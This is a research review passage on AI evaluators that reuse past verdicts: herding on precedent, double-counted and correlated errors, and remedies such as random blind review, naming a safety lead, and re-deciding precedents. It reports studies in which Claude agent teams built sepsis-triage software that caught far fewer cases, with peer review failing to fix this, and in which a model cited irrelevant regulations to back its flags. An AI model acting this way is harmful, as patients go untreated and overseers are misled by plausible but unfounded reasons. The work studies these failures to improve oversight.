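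The closest practical example is *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes a content-moderation system for the Chinese social media platform Xiaohongshu. Twenty expert moderators labelled 50,000 posts in five rounds. In each round, a random 10 per cent of the labels went through double-blind review, and the moderators had to redo the work unless agreement exceeded 95 per cent. The review checked human labels before the system used them, and Lu and colleagues did not test a version without it, so the benefit of reviewing settled AI verdicts this way is an inference.

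The case for random review is strongest when evaluators reuse earlier verdicts. If twenty later verdicts rely on the same mistake and each has a 10 per cent chance of review, there is an 88 per cent chance that a reviewer examines at least one. But the reviewer has to judge the case without seeing the precedent, and must not be prone to the same mistake, as a copy of the original evaluator would probably approve it every time.

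### Naming who must check

Adding evaluators can also make each one check less carefully. Srinivasan and colleagues had teams of nine Claude agents, one manager and eight programmers, write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep costs low, but doing both was impossible.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two other models. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the researchers told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

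Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped in most cases. Combining this with a written safety specification from the manager was the most reliable remedy. Across all the models, software written by single agents caught 24 points more sepsis cases than software written by teams. The gap fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender.

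The study used only Claude models, and the agents were building software, so applying the result to panels of evaluators is an inference. Software that misses fewer sepsis cases also results in more patients being treated and higher costs. Naming a checker makes a check more likely but doesn't make it independent, since a safety lead that runs on the same model as the rest of the team will probably miss the same problems.

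### Evaluators that reuse past verdicts

Some systems show evaluators past verdicts so that similar cases get similar treatment. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), models judge a message after seeing the five most similar earlier messages and the decision on each.

Lu and colleagues' system relies entirely on precedent. It finds the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000, and each one that is similar enough to the new post counts as a vote for its own label. If none is, the post goes to a person. When the platform changed its policy, the operators only had to update the labels in the library. The system's average precision, the share of its labels that were correct, fell from 84.6 to 82.9 per cent, while a retrained model's fell from 77.2 to 65.1 per cent.

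The system herds by design. It does not independently assess whether a new post breaks the rules, so its verdict adds no evidence beyond what the library already contains. This does little harm while the library contains only experts' labels. If the operators added the system's own verdicts, later votes would count the same labels several times. Lu and colleagues warn that near-identical cases can amplify correlated labelling errors, and recommend keeping the cases in a library distinct.

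*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026) examines a similar risk in AI agents that grade their own past work and use the grades to choose which examples to reuse. This can help if work that looks right usually is right, but otherwise errors lead to more errors. Regrading the work with a stronger model, or one from a different family, did not automatically solve the problem.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) separated the influence of a past case's recorded decision from that of its facts in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a refund policy or similar rules, a borderline request, and three past cases nearly identical to it. They varied the past cases' facts and recorded decisions independently. The table shows how often the model approved the request.

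| Recorded decisions | Past cases whose facts support approval | Past cases whose facts support denial |
|---|---|---|
| All "approve" | 44% | 74% |
| None shown | 33% | 59% |
| All "deny" | 6% | 29% |

Changing the decisions recorded in the past cases from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 percentage points on average. Stronger past requests lowered approval, perhaps because a borderline request looks weak next to three strong ones. This effect was about as large on requests that human annotators would have approved as on those they would have denied, so it wasn't just correcting the model's mistakes. Even correctly decided precedents lowered approval, from 55 per cent with no past cases to 44 or 29 per cent.

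Giving weight to precedents in close cases can be reasonable, and the model sensibly gave less weight to less similar ones. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, their recorded decisions shifted approval by only 9 points. But a system that searches for the most similar cases will tend to find near-copies of the request being judged. These have the most influence, and the decisions in them may repeat one another's errors.

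Yao and colleagues also tested a safeguard in which a model decides each past case again, from its facts alone, before the evaluator sees it. When a quarter of the recorded decisions were reversed at random, the errors shifted the evaluator's decisions by 18 points. Deciding the cases again reduced the shift to 6 points or less, and hiding the recorded decisions reduced it to 3.

When the researchers instead reversed the decisions on the cases that the search was most likely to find, the shift was 40 points. Deciding the cases again reduced this to 5 to 10 points, compared with 17 for hiding the decisions. However, deciding again needs extra model calls and introduces its own errors. On the researchers' main measure, which counts those errors, it removed only 31 to 50 per cent of the shift, short of their 70 per cent target.

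### What a stored verdict should carry

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests asking three questions about an evaluator's memory: what it stores, how selectively the evaluator reads it back, and what event authorizes an update. Cascade models suggest some answers, although these are inferences, not tested designs. Besides the verdict, the memory should record the reasons for it, whether the evaluator reached it blind, and how many independent judgments support it.

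Storing the reasons behind a precedent lets a later evaluator check whether the precedent applies. It also seems to improve accuracy a little. In *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025), removing the stored reasons lowered a moderation system's overall performance by about 2 per cent.

But plausible reasons may have little to do with the verdict. Chaughule and colleagues replaced the regulations in some cases with ones that did not apply. Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 90 per cent of the violations, and it quoted an irrelevant regulation word for word in 50 of its 123 flags. The system's citation check accepted all of these quotations because it tested only whether the text existed. A store would need a separate check that the cited rule fits the facts.

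Recording whether a verdict was blind prevents double counting. Suppose three evaluators have accepted the same kind of answer. The first judged blind, and the other two formed their own views before seeing its verdict. One agreed, while the other wanted to reject the answer but deferred to the first. If only the final verdicts are stored, the record shows three acceptances, which would justify odds of 12.7 to 1 in favour of the answer if each were an independent judgment that is right 70 per cent of the time. With the blind first views included, the record shows two acceptances and one rejection, which justify odds of only 7 to 3.

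The number of independent judgments is harder to record, because two stored verdicts may rely on the same earlier reading. Each verdict should list the blind readings behind it and the model that made each one. Software could then count each reading once and adjust for correlated errors. Using the figures from *SynthAVE*, two readings by models from the same family count as 1.3 independent judgments, and two by models from different families count as 1.5.

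Putting these figures in the prompt may not be enough. Zhong and colleagues found that models adjusted too little for advisers' stated accuracy, so they might also give too little weight to a note that ten verdicts rest on one reading. A safer design would have the evaluator judge without seeing the precedents, then have software combine its verdict with them.

A store also needs new readings. If a stored verdict binds later evaluators, a new reading can't change the outcome, so developers have little reason to pay for one, just as binding precedent can weaken a judge's reason to investigate. Developers could instead have evaluators decide a random tenth of cases without seeing precedents. After 110 similar cases, the store would have about eleven of these blind readings. If each is right 70 per cent of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time.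 If the readings come from models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the majority is right only 72 per cent of the time under the beta model.
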